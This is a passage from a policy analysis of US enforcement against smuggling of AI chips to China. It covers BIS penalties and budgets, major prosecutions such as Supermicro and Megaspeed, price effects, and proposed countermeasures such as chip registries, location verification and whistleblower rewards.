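If BIS could base the fine on the $3 million sale in China instead, the maximum would be $6 million, and smugglers would lose money on average if their chance of having to pay it were above about 41%.

For any shipment of AI chips worth over $600,000, the maximum penalty of twice the shipment's value exceeds the roughly $1.2 million per transaction allowed under the law on arms exports. Peters compared the limit unfavourably with that law, which is misleading for AI chips. Collecting the money is the harder problem, because a front company can close and a trader in Shenzhen may own nothing that a US court can seize.

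In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) testified that the agency's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the large settlements he listed were with Applied Materials ($252 million), Cadence ($95 million) and Bosch ($36 million), and concerned chip-making equipment, design software and other electronics. These are established companies with a lot of business to lose in the United States, so their fines are weak evidence of what an AI chip smuggler should expect.

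Prison is a more serious threat to anyone who lives in the United States or travels there. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years.

### BIS's money and staff

BIS has grown since 2023, when a single officer in Singapore covered six countries.

| Fiscal year | Whole BIS budget | Enforcement budget | Enforcement posts | Enforcement officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
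| 2023 | – | – | About 240 | 9 |
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million | – | – |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The 2023 figure for officials abroad counts only export control officers, so the increase to 25 may be smaller than it looks. The totals for 2026 and 2027 come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. Congress may not grant the full 2027 request. For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $303 million, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and got $235 million.

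These budgets cover every product that BIS controls. Megaspeed alone imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, 38 times the enforcement budget for 2026. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers likely made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, which is also more than that budget. Kessler testified that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Four months later, BIS began requiring licences for most chip sales to five countries, which gave its staff many more buyers to check.

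### The main cases

The table shows where the best-known cases stood on 9 December 2026.

| Case | Goods | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion worth of servers | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in its audit | Under criminal investigation, not charged |
| Singapore | $390 million worth of servers | Three people charged with fraud in 2025 |
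| Greg Lui, California | Over $300 million worth of servers | Arrested and charged in October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers, about $170 million | Charged in March 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | About $160 million worth of chips | A company and its owner pleaded guilty, two other men charged |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | At least 400 A100s | One guilty plea in December 2026 |

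#### Supermicro

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, people inside the server maker Supermicro steered orders to a company in Southeast Asia that passed the servers on to China. The conspirators allegedly used false documents and non-working replica servers to mislead inspectors from Supermicro and the Commerce Department.

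If that is true, an end-use check can fail even when an inspector visits the right warehouse. The company's internal checks partly worked, since some compliance staff raised concerns. But prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, pressed them to "speed up their compliance review", as AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports. Compliance staff are in a weak position when a senior executive who wants the sale presses them.

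Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former Supermicro manager, is a fugitive, as is Shuwei Shao, the Chinese executive whom prosecutors added to the case on 8 December. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

Blocking a company by name does little if the people behind it can order through another company. Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed as a customer from February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). But $510 million worth of Supermicro's servers allegedly reached China that April and May, and in July Liaw allegedly asked Shao, who prosecutors say was working for Megaspeed, to order 256 more.

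#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's audit found about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and follows US export rules. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia did not add the company to its no-sale list until June 2025.

Jensen Huang explained the delay to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that buyers often keep servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, and that Nvidia eventually got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

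That makes Nvidia's earlier statement that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips less reassuring, though the statement may rest on visits that Megaspeed allowed later. Five days after the hearing, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang himself broke the law.

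#### Smaller US cases

Most of the other US defendants allegedly ran or used small companies that bought chips in the United States and sent them through third countries:

- Prosecutors allege that Lui used false paperwork, and an FBI official said he had sold to the Chinese government, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).
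- Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly planned to ship through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* (2026). Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, puts their order at 750 servers.
- The Houston investigation is unusual because officers got hold of many of the chips. They seized more than $50 million worth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.
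- Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never sold any property, served as a front for exports through Malaysia and Thailand, the U.S. Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology* alleges. A Tampa man has since pleaded guilty, Axelbank (2026), in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, reports.

The penalties in these announcements are legal maximums, and judges often impose much less. The owner of the Houston company faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing planned for February 2026, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Other traders will learn more from the sentences judges impose in the first few cases than from these maximums.

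#### Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia

US prosecutors cannot arrest a fugitive in China, and they need another government's help to arrest one in a transit country. The transit country can also bring its own case. Singapore charged its three suspects with fraud, so prosecutors there did not have to enforce US export controls. Epoch AI's database has two entries, under the names Li Ming and Aperia, that add up to $390 million, the same amount as in the Singapore case. The entries probably refer to that case, which would make it worth about 15,600 H100s.

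Taiwanese authorities carried out raids in June 2026. Many of the Supermicro servers had allegedly passed through the company's facilities in Taiwan on their way to Southeast Asia. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export or tranship US-made AI chips, but expensive servers kept reaching China from there in 2026. So either smugglers avoided the requirement or officials did not enforce it strictly.

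### What the crackdowns did to prices and routes

A B300 server cost about $570,000 in China at the end of 2025, before the Supermicro arrests, and about $2.5 million by 10 October 2026. Some of that increase came from a worldwide shortage. The rent for a B300 on Liquid Compute's index rose by 70% over roughly the same period. If the price in China had risen only that much, a server would have cost:

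$570,000 × 1.7 ≈ $970,000

The actual price was about 2.6 times higher. Enforcement could explain some of the remaining increase, but so could the Chinese government's refusal to let in most H200s, speculation, or demand that grew faster in China than elsewhere. Enforcement could therefore have raised the price by a factor of roughly 2.6 at most.

The timing of the price increase fits the raids in Taiwan better than the March arrests. The price rose by between 10% and 40% from April to late June, then doubled by September. The March arrests may have had little immediate effect because the alleged operation had already lost its supply. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through company long before prosecutors announced charges.

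Customs figures for 2026 show no overall decline in the trade. Enforcement may still have prevented a larger increase, since the profit on each server had grown several-fold.

#### Deterrence and displacement

When officials close a smuggling operation, other smugglers may take over its customers:

net reduction = chips the operation moved × (1 − share that others replace)

Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case, or 40,000 a year. If other smugglers replaced three-quarters of that supply, shutting down the operation would reduce smuggling by only 10,000 chips a year.

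How much of a disrupted operation's smuggling others can replace depends on what it had that was hard to get. Many people can rent a warehouse or book a flight, but far fewer can obtain thousands of scarce chips from a server maker without arousing suspicion. Removing an insider who can do so should therefore reduce smuggling more than arresting a courier, whose replacement may cost only a little more. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the disruption of several large operations might reduce the flow of smuggled chips.

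The routes that C4ADS and US prosecutors have described are limited evidence of displacement, because many were in use at the same time between 2023 and 2025. They show that smugglers had alternatives before the crackdowns, but not that a crackdown made anyone switch. Better evidence would be a fall in server shipments from one country soon after arrests there, followed by a rise from another.

Smuggling could plausibly shift towards the United States itself after the November rule, which exempts US-headquartered buyers in the five countries from its licence requirement. Kozlowskyj points out that Chinese companies operating in the United States may buy advanced chips there. Some US companies with Chinese owners have already leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation reported in ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security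 Concerns* (2026). Those deals were not necessarily illegal, but a smuggler could use the same kind of company to buy servers.

### Proposed countermeasures

#### Stronger checks on customers

Grunewald and Fist want chip companies to investigate buyers more thoroughly, require their distributors to do the same, and report these efforts to BIS. Harithas proposes in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that the US government certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. The shipping companies would have to tell BIS when a shipment was late, so that BIS could send an inspector before the chips became harder to trace.

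These checks would make buying harder for smugglers, particularly for new companies with no real business. Huang objects that smuggling happens too far down the supply chain for Nvidia to follow, among "our customers' customers' customer". This objection is fair for a server that changes hands several times, but less convincing for large orders from a direct customer. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed shows that it can act on suspicion. Checks by sellers still have an inherent weakness because the seller earns money if the buyer passes, as the Supermicro allegations illustrate.

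#### A chip registry

Grunewald and Fist also propose that exporters and owners notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves between countries or changes hands. They think BIS could require this under its existing powers. The notifications would give BIS something close to a registry of who owns each chip and where it should be.

A registry would make inspections far more effective, because an inspector could pick chips at random from a list. If a share *m* of a company's servers is missing, the chance of discovering this by checking *k* of them is:

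chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

Nvidia's audit failed to find 37% of Megaspeed's chips. With that share missing, checking ten servers at random would reveal the problem 99% of the time. If only 5% were missing, checking ten servers would reveal it 40% of the time, and an inspector would need to check about 60 to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

The calculation assumes that the owner lets inspectors check any server they choose, that inspectors can tell a working server from a replica, and that registry entries are truthful. A smuggler can lie to a registry, but prosecutors can charge each lie as an additional false statement, and investigators could trace a chip found in China to its last registered owner.

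#### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for checking whether they are still where they should be. One method is to send a chip a coded question over the internet and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = 150 km × reply time in milliseconds

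If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The chip also needs to contain a secret key, so that another machine can't answer in its place.

Such a check would alert BIS within days if a buyer's chips stopped responding or moved. BIS could not recover smuggled chips this way, but it could block the buyer's next order. Smugglers who rely on repeated bulk purchases would be hurt most.

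The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account therefore depends on his word, but the reply-timing method needs no exotic technology.

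Tracking could also deter lawful customers. Chinese regulators were already suspicious of the H20, and a chip that reports its location would give them a stronger reason to refuse it.

Others think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", and gives the department up to a year to impose one. Rehman objects that owners can prepare for an inspection they expect. Because of the delay, chips exported before the requirement takes effect could also remain untracked, and smugglers may pay extra for them.

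The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. It was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with a measure that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that the House could vote that week. Nvidia successfully lobbied against a different chip measure in the previous year's defence bill.

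#### Payments to whistleblowers

Grunewald and Fist propose rewards for people who report smuggling, modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and their reports have helped it collect at least $7 billion since 2011. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in April 2025 to create a similar programme for export controls.

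Informants could earn far more than most people in the trade do. One reported order of 2,400 H100s was worth $120 million, so the maximum fine would be $240 million and the informant's share would be $24 million to $72 million. By contrast, the middleman who arranged transport for two B300 servers expected about $1,500.

Rewards would also make large operations riskier than small ones. If each person who knows about a scheme has a 2% chance of reporting it, a group of five has about a 10% chance of being exposed, and a group of thirty about 45%. That risk would offset some of the savings from smuggling in bulk. But a reward that comes out of a penalty is worth nothing if the smuggler can't pay, so the programme would work best against manufacturers, distributors and cloud companies with money in the United States.

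#### A larger budget

More agents could increase every risk a smuggler weighs, since they would make more inspections, seizures and arrests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the extra staff would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. The enforcement unit's past average return supports him. Peters testified that the unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, or $3.20 for every dollar of funding.

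An additional agent may bring in less revenue than the average agent, because a few large settlements can account for most of a year's total. Revenue is also a poor target for anti-smuggling work, because it encourages agents to pursue rich companies. An agent who shuts down a front company in Johor may collect no fine but still keep thousands of chips out of China.
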